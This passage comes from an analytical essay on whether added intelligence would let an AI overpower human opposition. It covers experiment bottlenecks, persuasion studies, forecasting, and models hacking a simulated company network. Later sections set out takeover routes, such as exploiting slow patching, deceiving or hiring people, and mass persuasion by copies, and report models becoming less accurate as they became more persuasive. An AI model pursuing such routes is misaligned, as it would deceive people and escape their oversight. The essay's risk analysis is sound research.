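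The refutation also doesn't settle P versus NP, because the new running time is still far from polynomial. The method doesn't help with every hard problem either. Translating the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities) into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the gain disappears, and the best known method for it still takes roughly $2^n$ steps. Proofs that assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis no longer support their conclusions, though those conclusions may still be true.

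In these results, more thinking showed that a supposed barrier did not exist, in a field where experts had looked hard for a way through. We should therefore put less trust in any limit supported mainly by clever people's failure to beat it. But the results are poor evidence that machines will now solve hard practical problems faster. Aaronson wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of the hundreds of results OpenAI had released earlier in the month, though he expected the ideas behind them to be useful eventually. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) adds that OpenAI's system had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given.

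Even if P and NP differ, intractability is a weak defence against a capable planner, because these limits concern exact answers in the worst case. A delivery firm can usually accept a route 2% longer than the shortest one. Ben Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, recalls that when Jack Edmonds needed a word for a practical method in 1965, he looked up "efficient" in a dictionary and found "adequate in operation or performance". Recht thinks complexity theory has since lost sight of that practical question. A machine seeking power would need only an adequate plan. Cryptography is the main exception, because its designers deliberately make the typical case hard and a nearly correct guess at the key is useless.

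### Missing data

Sometimes the obstacle is that the evidence doesn't contain the answer. We can see when this happens from Bayes' rule for comparing two theories, A and B:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{probability of the data if A is true}}{\text{probability of the data if B is true}}$$

If both theories make the existing data equally probable, the fraction is 1, and the data can't favour either theory however long anyone studies them. More thinking then helps only if it reveals a consequence of a theory that nobody had worked out, or a reason to have started from different odds, such as one theory being much simpler.

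Einstein's theory of gravity is the favourite example of how far thinking can go. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that physicists waited eight years for new data to test it, until astronomers photographed stars near the Sun during the 1919 eclipse. But the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory did not explain. Yudkowsky and Soares think careful reasoners could have accepted Einstein's theory on that basis, and that scientists insist on new observations partly to guard against hindsight and cheating.

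Einstein finished the theory in 1915, so the eight-year wait has to start from 1911, when he published an earlier prediction of how much the Sun bends starlight. That prediction was half the correct value. He corrected it by completing the theory, before any eclipse had tested either number, which is a clear case of thinking replacing an experiment. The prediction waiting for a test was therefore wrong for the first four of those eight years.

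Today's particle physicists, by contrast, have plenty of ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, observes in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

Human experts show the same dependence on evidence. Sotala cites work by the psychologist James Shanteau, who listed professions by how well their experienced members perform. Chess masters, test pilots and weather forecasters do well, while stockbrokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists do badly. One reason was feedback, since a forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained. In fields with poor feedback, experienced people are sometimes not much better than novices. Weather forecasters do well even though weather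 is chaotic. Chaos limits how far ahead they can predict, but they can become very good within that range.

### The shopping trip

The limit that Yudkowsky and Soares take most seriously is time. Suppose a shopping trip takes three hours, with two hours on horseback and one hour in the shop. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travelling to 12 minutes, so the trip now takes an hour and 12 minutes. That is only 2.5 times faster. In general, if a share $p$ of the original time speeds up by a factor $s$, the whole job speeds up by

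$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Here $p$ is 2/3 and $s$ is 10, which gives a speedup of $1/(1/3 + 1/15) = 2.5$. The hour in the shop remains however fast the vehicle is, so the trip can't be made more than three times faster.

For research, $p$ is the share of time spent thinking, and the rest is spent waiting for experiments and other physical processes. The table below applies the formula to a tenfold increase in thinking speed and to the 10,000-fold increase that Yudkowsky and Soares derived from the speed of transistors.

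| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 67% | 2.5 times | 3 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 99 times |

The extra factor of a thousand makes almost no difference in the first row but a large difference in the last. Whether fast thinking transforms a field therefore depends mostly on how much waiting the field requires and whether better thinking can reduce it.

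Yudkowsky and Soares argue that more thinking can reduce the time spent waiting for experiments. In the shopping example, a driver with a good list might spend 15 minutes in the shop instead of an hour. With the faster car, the trip would then take 27 minutes, which is 6.7 times faster than the original and exceeds the supposed maximum of three. Yudkowsky and Soares offer six ways to shorten the wait. One is to get more out of existing data, as Einstein did with Mercury's orbit, which works when the data contain the answer.

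Another way to avoid a slow experiment is to find a faster test that is just as reliable. With satellites, for example, you can use clocks to check Einstein's theory of relativity in less than a day. But the total time should then include the time it took to develop space flight. Also, some slow effects have no early sign to measure.

A reasoner could also run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel and take the majority result. If each test is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority result of 25 tests is right about 98% of the time. This method fails if the tests share a flaw. For example, if a drug cures mice but does nothing for people, 25 mouse studies will all give the wrong answer about people.

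Parallel testing can also replace a sequence of experiments, but it requires many more tests. Suppose a process has five stages, with four options at each stage, and each test takes a month. If each choice depends on the result of the previous stage, a laboratory that tests all four options at once needs five months and 20 tests. If it can set up every complete combination in advance, it needs only one month but must run $4^5$, or 1,024, tests. More thinking could reduce that number by ruling out bad combinations. Otherwise, saving those four months requires about fifty times as many tests in total, and 256 times as many at once.

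Statisticians already combine several questions in one complicated experiment. A farmer testing seven additives can give each of eight plots a different mixture and estimate each additive's effect from the results, provided the additives don't interact much. A better reasoner could presumably untangle messier data than we can. Combining questions saves plots and money, but the crops still take a season to grow.

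The most ambitious suggestion is to build devices that do the experiments faster. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine asking a laboratory to make a single bacterium that carries the genes for every drug an AI wants to try, or one that responds to radio signals so that the AI needn't wait for human technicians. Neuroscientists can already do something similar by using light to make neurons fire. But somebody has to develop the device first, using the slow methods. It saves time over a long programme of research and may not help at all with the first experiment.

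Finally, a builder who is unsure which of ten guesses is right can sometimes skip the test by making something that works in all ten cases. The first GPS satellites carried two clock settings, one that allowed for relativity and one that didn't, which was easy because a satellite could hold both. The method fails when the guesses require incompatible designs, as they might for a bridge, or when none of the guesses is right.

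Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project as evidence that people do shorten bottlenecks. Planners expected it to take 15 years and $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, with most of the mapping done in the last two years using better methods and equipment. The project was only about 1.15 times as fast as planned, but the plan may already have allowed for better methods, so this comparison probably understates what ingenuity achieved. Amodei notes that the cost of reading genomes has since fallen by several orders of magnitude. That is better evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view, though the fall took decades.

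### Whether thinking can replace experiments

The shopping formula assumes that no amount of driving skill can substitute for time in the shop. Other models allow substitution. In Cotra's square-root model of AI research, a hundredfold increase in thinking makes progress ten times faster even with no extra computing power for experiments, and another hundredfold increase makes it ten times faster again. Under the shopping formula, if half the time is spent waiting, a hundredfold increase in thinking doesn't quite double the speed, and no increase, however large, could more than double it.

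The two models give similar answers for small increases in thinking but very different ones for large increases, which the risk argument depends on. Both can fit Cotra's figures for Anthropic if we allow for the problems getting harder. We'd need to know what happens when thinking grows another hundredfold and experiments don't to tell which model is right.

Construction probably fits the shopping formula better than research does, at least at first. If a factory takes six months to design and 30 months to build, designing it instantly would make the project only 1.2 times faster. A cleverer design might be quicker to build, but the builders would still need materials, machines and time for the concrete to set.

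### Amodei's estimate for biology

Amodei approaches the same question as an economist would. He proposes asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. Other factors can limit those returns, just as more pilots won't help an air force much if it has run out of planes. His list of limiting factors includes missing data, chaos, the speed of the outside world, physical laws and constraints from humans, such as the rules for clinical trials.

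He assumes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, runs 10 to 100 times faster than a person and exists in millions of copies. He guesses that it could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, a tenfold speed-up. By the shopping formula, if thinking took no time, a tenfold speed-up would mean that unavoidable waiting had made up a tenth of the original time, and a hundredfold speed-up would mean that it had made up a hundredth.

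He expects high returns because of the history of discovery. He thinks that perhaps one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of biology's progress. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

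The CRISPR example is less clear than Amodei suggests. Biologists didn't show by experiment that CRISPR protects bacteria from viruses until 2007, so for most of those 25 years they were missing facts as well as an idea. A brilliant reasoner might have guessed its function sooner and gone straight to the right experiment, which would have saved years, but not all 25.

Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten, which is at least as large a speed-up. His explanation is that the delay is roughly constant. If a discovery needs five experiments in a row and each takes a year, nobody can make it in less than five years, but a thousand laboratories could make a thousand such discoveries in that time. More thinking and more laboratories would produce more discoveries without making the first one arrive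 sooner. This matters to the risk argument because a machine that had to act within months would be much more limited than one that could wait a decade without interference.

Clinical trials show how a better idea can shorten a test. Amodei argues that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and it takes a huge study to distinguish that from chance. As a rule, the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many. The COVID vaccines worked very well, and regulators approved the mRNA versions in nine months. Amodei thinks two months would have been justified. Even when the effect is large, doctors still have to watch patients long enough to see whether they benefit and whether anything goes wrong.

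Amodei expects intelligence to get round many of these bottlenecks over time, perhaps by replacing animal experiments with cell cultures or simulations. A commenter on *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a forum copy of his essay, thinks he is too cautious and asks, fairly, how anyone could be confident that there are no ways to speed up or get round most of them. Amodei doesn't claim that there are none. He and the commenter disagree about how long this would take, and neither has measured it.

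### Choosing what to test

If AI speeds up thinking but not testing, untested ideas will pile up, and their quality will matter more than their number. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month and one in 20 is right, so it makes a discovery about every two months. If AI supplies ten times as many hypotheses of the same quality, the queue grows but the rate of discovery stays the same. If AI instead doubles the share that are right, the laboratory makes a discovery about every month with the same equipment.

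*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) focuses on this problem of selection. If reasoning becomes abundant, scientists have to decide which candidates to simulate or test in the laboratory, weighing each one's plausibility, the cost of testing it and how much the result would reduce uncertainty. Google's Co-Scientist debates and ranks biomedical hypotheses, but human experts still chose which ones to test in the laboratory. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) is more hopeful. It argues that even where physical experiments limit the pace of research, AI can improve the design of the next experiment by comparing earlier results with competing hypotheses on a scale that no individual could match.

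Both are right that better choices would get more out of the same laboratories. But current systems may not choose better, since most models performed close to chance when Baig and colleagues asked them to pick between research proposals. If that judgement improves, the returns to thinking in slow sciences could rise sharply even if experiments run no faster.

A machine seeking control could also avoid the slow sciences where possible. Someone testing an attack on a computer system learns within seconds whether it worked and can try again thousands of times a day, so they spend very little time waiting. A plan that required a new disease, a new weapon or a robot factory would involve far more waiting. The returns premise is therefore much more plausible for some routes to power than for others, and limits on biology or construction offer little protection if controlling computers is enough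 to gain power.

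## Whether more thinking overcomes human institutions and opponents

A machine that worked only through computers would avoid most of the waiting that slows biology and construction, but it would still have to deal with the people who own the computers. People notice when something is wrong, refuse requests, go to court and buy AI systems of their own. The returns premise has to hold against human opposition too, even though people can adapt to whatever the machine does.

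### An asteroid and a tiger

In 2008 Yudkowsky compared an asteroid with a tiger to explain how an opponent differs from a hazard. A large asteroid carries enormous energy, but people who spotted it early enough could deflect it, perhaps with just a can of black paint, and the asteroid wouldn't do anything to counteract the paint. A tiger is harder to deal with because it reacts. If you run, it follows you, and if you climb a tree, it waits underneath. But it can react only to the kinds of things that tigers evolved to handle, so a person who comes back with a tank or poisoned meat beats it easily.

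Anyone who expects a superintelligence to defeat humanity is in effect comparing humanity to a tiger facing humans. The comparison is imperfect because people can adapt to a new kind of attack if they notice it and survive the first round. A tiger never learns what a tank is, but an army that loses to tanks starts building anti-tank guns.

Elo ratings show how much adaptation can matter. Suppose a machine and its human opponents start with equal ratings, and further thinking raises the machine's rating by 400 points. Its odds of winning rise to ten to one, or about 91%. If the humans then adopt a tool that adds 300 points to their rating, the machine's lead drops to 100 points and it wins about 64% of the time, even though it is as good as it was before. An improvement against a combination lock or a disease isn't lost in this way.

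### Grace's doubts about overwhelming power

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, gives several reasons to doubt that superhuman intelligence would bring overwhelming power. She begins with where human power comes from, comparing Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob is powerful because millions of people shared and accumulated their discoveries, and because banks and the internet help him coordinate with strangers.

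If that is right, we shouldn't expect a machine slightly smarter than a person to outdo a society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. Grace concedes that AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating. But they would also need jobs, legal rights and people willing to listen to them, all of which humans could withhold.

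Grace also argues that the machine's opponents would have AI too. A system that makes art by itself would have been far faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of late 2022 who used AI tools. She does see advantages in a machine that pursues goals by itself. Someone who multiplies quickly in their head will use the skill all day, while someone with a calculator gets it out only for important decisions. She therefore expects such machines to have more of an advantage in fast-changing situations than in large, slow projects.

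Employers may also distrust a system whose values they can't check, and prefer a person with tools even if the system is somewhat better at the job. In a contest, both sides can improve without either gaining an advantage. Grace imagines incredible virtual prosecutors facing incredible virtual defence attorneys, with the same verdicts as before.

These objections are strongest against a small number of machines that are only somewhat smarter than people. Grace herself says the outcome probably depends on how much thinking the machines do in total. She thinks machines with the combined ability of a million human civilizations probably could take over. She considers the risk a reasonable concern but doesn't see how anyone could think disaster overwhelmingly likely.

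### The conquistadors

In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a modest lead can be enough to overcome opponents, because groups of humans have repeatedly used relatively small advantages in science, technology and planning to dominate other groups. Their example is the Spanish conquistadors, who had the same kind of brain as the people they conquered. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a machine with a much better mind should therefore have a much larger advantage.

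Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with roughly 500 soldiers, and Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men.

Historians don't explain the Spanish conquests by technology and planning alone. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall emphasizes disease and divisions among the native peoples. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520 and killed an Aztec emperor within months after he took power. The Tlaxcalans, who were old enemies of the Aztecs, and other local peoples supplied tens of thousands of fighters for the Spanish side. Pizarro arrived just as the Incas were finishing a civil war.

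Cortés's own campaign suggests how much these things mattered. In the summer of 1520 the Aztecs drove him out of Tenochtitlan and killed several hundred of his men, although he had steel, horses and guns. He took the city the following year, after smallpox had ravaged it, with a far larger allied army, Spanish reinforcements and a small fleet on the surrounding lake. So much had changed that we can't say how much he owed to better planning.

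The famous conquests are also a biased sample. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men who had much the same advantages, and only four survivors reached Mexico.

Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that finding allies takes skill, and that Cortés was good at it. A machine might likewise exploit rivalries between companies or governments, so the historians' explanation is only partly reassuring. But the machine would have to find people who wanted its help against someone else, as Cortés did with the Tlaxcalans, who had reasons to fight the Aztecs long before any Spaniard arrived. The case also fits Grace's view quite well, since Cortés used the inventions of a whole continent and not just his own intelligence.

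### Intelligence, income and office

Data on individuals show that intelligence helps, though not overwhelmingly. Grace cites rough estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn between $6,000 and $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected representatives are only slightly smarter than average, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, "isn't a major force in the world." She adds that people who become very rich and famous through their minds are more often writers or comedians, who display their cleverness, than scientists or engineers, who use it to make decisions about the world.

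The income figures don't isolate the effect of intelligence. People with high IQs often had other advantages, such as a better education, which would make intelligence look more useful than it is. But some very clever people choose a university job over a better-paid one at a bank, which would make it look less useful.

A larger problem is that these studies include only humans, so we can't infer from them what a machine could achieve. We also can't extrapolate the results to a machine with an IQ of 1,000, because IQ ranks people against each other. Testers set the average at 100 and one standard deviation at 15 points, so fewer than one person in the world would be expected to score above about 195. A machine might also differ from people in ways other than intelligence. It might have no vote or body, but it might do far more in a day than one person can by running thousands of copies of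 itself.

Grace anticipates the objection that humans are too similar to one another for such data to matter. She replies that in chess, the gap between the best and worst players is about 2,000 Elo points, while guesses at the gap between amateur and random play run from 400 to 2,800. The human range in chess is therefore large, so her reply works well there, but nobody has a similar scale for politics.

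Comparisons between species don't help much more. Yudkowsky has pointed out that no chimpanzee runs a company and that social skills come from the brain, but humans differ from chimpanzees in language and culture as well as in intelligence. Grace observes that elephants don't rule over gnats, but the two hardly compete for anything. We can conclude that a mind far less intelligent than ours can't hold power in human society, but not how much more power a far more intelligent mind would gain.

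### Experiments on persuasion

Persuasion studies offer more direct evidence, because researchers can vary the model and measure how much people change their minds. In the largest such study of 2025, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used 19 language models to try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after talking to a model.

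Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model made it about 1.6 points more persuasive. At that rate, gaining another ten points from scale alone would take about two million times as much computing power. Other methods took much less computing power. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o of the same size but with different later training differed by 3.5 points, more than the study predicted from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

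These returns diminish steeply, but a few points can still decide a close vote. The changes can also last, with 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remaining after a month. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists an experiment in which a short conversation reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 points, and the effect was still there two months later.

Newer models have become more persuasive than some human campaigning. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people in total. On one immigration policy, a conversation with a model raised support by about 20 percentage points, compared with about 14 for a campaign video. Earlier research had found older models no better than such advertisements. But the video lasted at most a minute, while the models typically wrote over 600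 words in a seven-turn conversation, so some of the difference may be due to length.

The hardest test so far set AI against elite debaters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, spent an average of eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than they did. Then 43 of the debaters practised for about eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

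The researchers next made the AI write at human speed, in messages of about 50 words, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It had normally written 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The AI seems to have won by supplying more information in the same time, rather than by making better arguments per word. That is still an advantage in writing, where nothing forces a machine to slow down, but it may matter much less in a meeting where everyone has to take turns speaking.

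Getting people to act is a different problem from changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, with 14,779 participants overall. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most weren't the ones that got the most signatures. In another study by some of the same researchers, AI raised over three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers.

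Signing a petition takes little effort, though, and the researchers paid people to take part. They suggest that the main bottleneck may be getting people to engage with an AI at all. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) adds that earlier studies mostly dealt with public policy and used American and British participants. Nobody argued the other side in these conversations. In an election, a rival campaign could use the same models, and a voter who heard from both might end up close to where they started.

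### Forecasting and running a shop

A machine also has to predict what its opponents will do. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares language models with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and projected that models would catch up around late 2026. GPT-4.5 is now old, so the trend in model scores is more informative than the gap between these two scores.

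Drawing level with the best humans wouldn't show how much further a machine could go. If an event really has a 70% chance of happening, the best possible forecast is 70%, and the expected score is

$$0.7 \times (1-0.7)^2 + 0.3 \times (0-0.7)^2 = 0.21$$

More thinking can't improve on this without new information about the event. Forecasts also don't affect the outcomes of most tournament questions, whereas an opponent who learns that you expect an attack from the north can attack from the south.

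Running a business tests how a machine deals with people who want something from it. In 2025, Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Employees talked it into giving them discounts, it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and the shop lost money. Later that year, newer models with better tools mostly stopped making losses, but people could still lead them into bad deals. All those models are well behind the current ones, so we can't infer from the results how GPT-6.2 Astra would do. The results do show a weakness that exams tend to miss, because exams don't usually involve people who keep pressing for what they want.

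The problem is worse for traders. A trader who finds a profitable pattern moves prices by using it, and others copy the trade, so the profit tends to shrink. A system that made money when tested on old market data might therefore make much less in a live market, especially once its competitors had similar systems.

### A simulated company network

The clearest recent jump in ability against human defences came in December 2026, when GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards off, broke into a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the network as the institute's hardest so far. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute had spent five months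 building the network, and its chief executive had expected it to hold out for much longer, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

No model had completed an easier network built by the AI Security Institute until April, when Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, as the institute reported at the time. The newer result is strong evidence that more capable models can overcome stronger fixed defences. A model with a success rate below about 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row, though twelve straight successes don't prove that a model always wins.

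The defences were fixed. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, notes that the network had automated protection but no human or AI team to respond to an attack. It was also small, with no real users. A setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The next version will test models that start outside the network separately from those that start with a foothold inside it. The institute also regards the result as a minimum, because better tools or more computing time might have improved it.

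A simple model shows what active defenders could change. Suppose each attempt to break in succeeds with probability $s$, and defenders catch a share $c$ of the failed attempts and then lock the intruder out for good. The intruder's chance of ever getting in is

$$P = \frac{s}{1-(1-s)(1-c)}$$

If $s$ is 20% and nobody is watching, $c$ is zero and the intruder eventually gets in. If defenders catch half the failures, the intruder's chance of ever getting in falls to 33%. A more skilled intruder, with $s$ doubled to 40%, has a 57% chance against the same defenders. Real defenders can't always lock an intruder out permanently, and they may not notice a successful break-in. But a test without defenders can't measure $c$.

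Other tests suggest that returns depend on the target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on security tasks involving real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%, but neither solved any at the top level of difficulty.

Defenders are getting better models too. In August, OpenAI gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol, days after saying it was delaying Astra because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Whether this is enough depends partly on how far defenders' models lag behind attackers' and how quickly defenders' organizations can act on what their own models find.

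### Slow institutions

Finding a flaw in software can be much quicker than getting everyone to fix it. Suppose AI systems report 5,000 flaws in a month, but the software's maintainers have time to check and repair only 200, or 4%. Unless it also helped with the repairs, a better model that found 10,000 flaws would not get any more of them fixed, and the share fixed would fall to 2%.

Delays like this are common wherever a result needs someone's approval. A maintainer has to check that a repair doesn't break anything else, and a hospital has to find a time when it can restart its computers. Laws need votes, and large contracts need signatures. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades, largely because of delays in adopting it. A machine that tried to gain power through official routes would also have to wait for approval, even if it could prepare the documents quickly.

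But the same slowness can help an attacker. A machine can break into a computer without permission, while the owner may need weeks to approve and install a repair. During those weeks, anyone who knows about the flaw can use it. Institutional delay may therefore raise the returns on thinking for a machine that attacks institutions, even though it lowers them for one that works through institutions.

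Legal authority is a more reliable obstacle. A court can order a bank to freeze an account, and the bank will usually obey, even if someone makes a persuasive case against it. An AI can't own property or hold office in its own name, so it would need people to do so for it. It could hire or deceive them, but each additional person might reveal what it is doing.

### Copies and willing helpers

The evidence so far compares one machine with one person or one organization. But a machine may not need to be more persuasive than a good human if it can talk to far more people. In the study with the debaters, a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. At that rate, a debater working eight hours a day would need about 800 years to speak once to each of ten million voters. Ten thousand copies of an AI, each holding one conversation at a time around the clock, would finish in about ten days.

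Copies could also share what they learned, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, so a phrase that worked in one conversation could spread to all the others the same day. But those ten million people would have to agree to talk, and rival campaigns could run copies too. Copies also share their weaknesses, so if a journalist catches one lying, readers will know what to look for in the rest.

People might also hand over authority voluntarily. A company could let an AI approve payments because it makes fewer mistakes than the staff, and then let it choose suppliers and managers. If competitors did the same, a company that insisted on human approval might lose business. No single decision would look like giving up control, and the AI wouldn't need to out-argue anyone. Patel's distinction between intelligence and authority is little reassurance in this case, because people would be giving the AI its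 authority.

Grace imagines AI systems that have no property or votes but speak very persuasively, and sees a constant risk that people will give them power because they claim to be an oppressed minority. She also offers a reason for calm. Most of the argument for AI risk applies to corporations too, since they pursue goals that differ from ours and can do things no individual can, yet people mostly keep them under control. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because corporations consist of people, who can refuse an order or call the police. A company run by copies of one AI would have fewer such people, and perhaps none in important positions.

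If people give power away, the returns premise matters less, because nobody is resisting. The important question is then whether they can take it back. An owner who can switch off the payment system tomorrow has only delegated a task. But if the company has dismissed everyone who knew how to make payments, switching the system off would be ruinous, even if the switch still works.

### Measuring returns against people who respond

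To find out whether returns hold up against human opponents, researchers should upgrade both sides. In a security test, they could run older and newer models as attackers against human teams that use older and newer models for defence. The results might look like this (the numbers are made up):

| | Defenders use the older model | Defenders use the newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers use the older model | 30% of attacks succeed | 10% |
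| Attackers use the newer model | 80% | 35% |

The newer model appears to help attackers greatly when defenders don't upgrade, raising their success rate from 30% to 80%. When both sides upgrade, attackers gain only five percentage points. If attackers' success in these matched contests rose with every generation, more thinking would be giving them a growing advantage. If it stayed flat or fell, most of the danger would come from attackers getting better models before defenders did. The Zero Energy result doesn't support either possibility, because nobody was defending.

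A persuasion experiment could use the same design, with a second AI arguing the opposite case and the same people returning a month later. The gain of 1.6 points per tenfold increase in computing power came from conversations without a rival. If the gain fell to nearly zero against a rival model of equal size, size would matter mainly to whoever had the larger model. Researchers should also record how many people agree to talk without pay.

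For institutions, the most useful figure is how long after a serious flaw is reported it gets repaired on most affected machines. Companies could also publish what share of their decisions an AI makes without approval, how often people reverse those decisions, and whether staff can still do the work with the AI switched off for a week.
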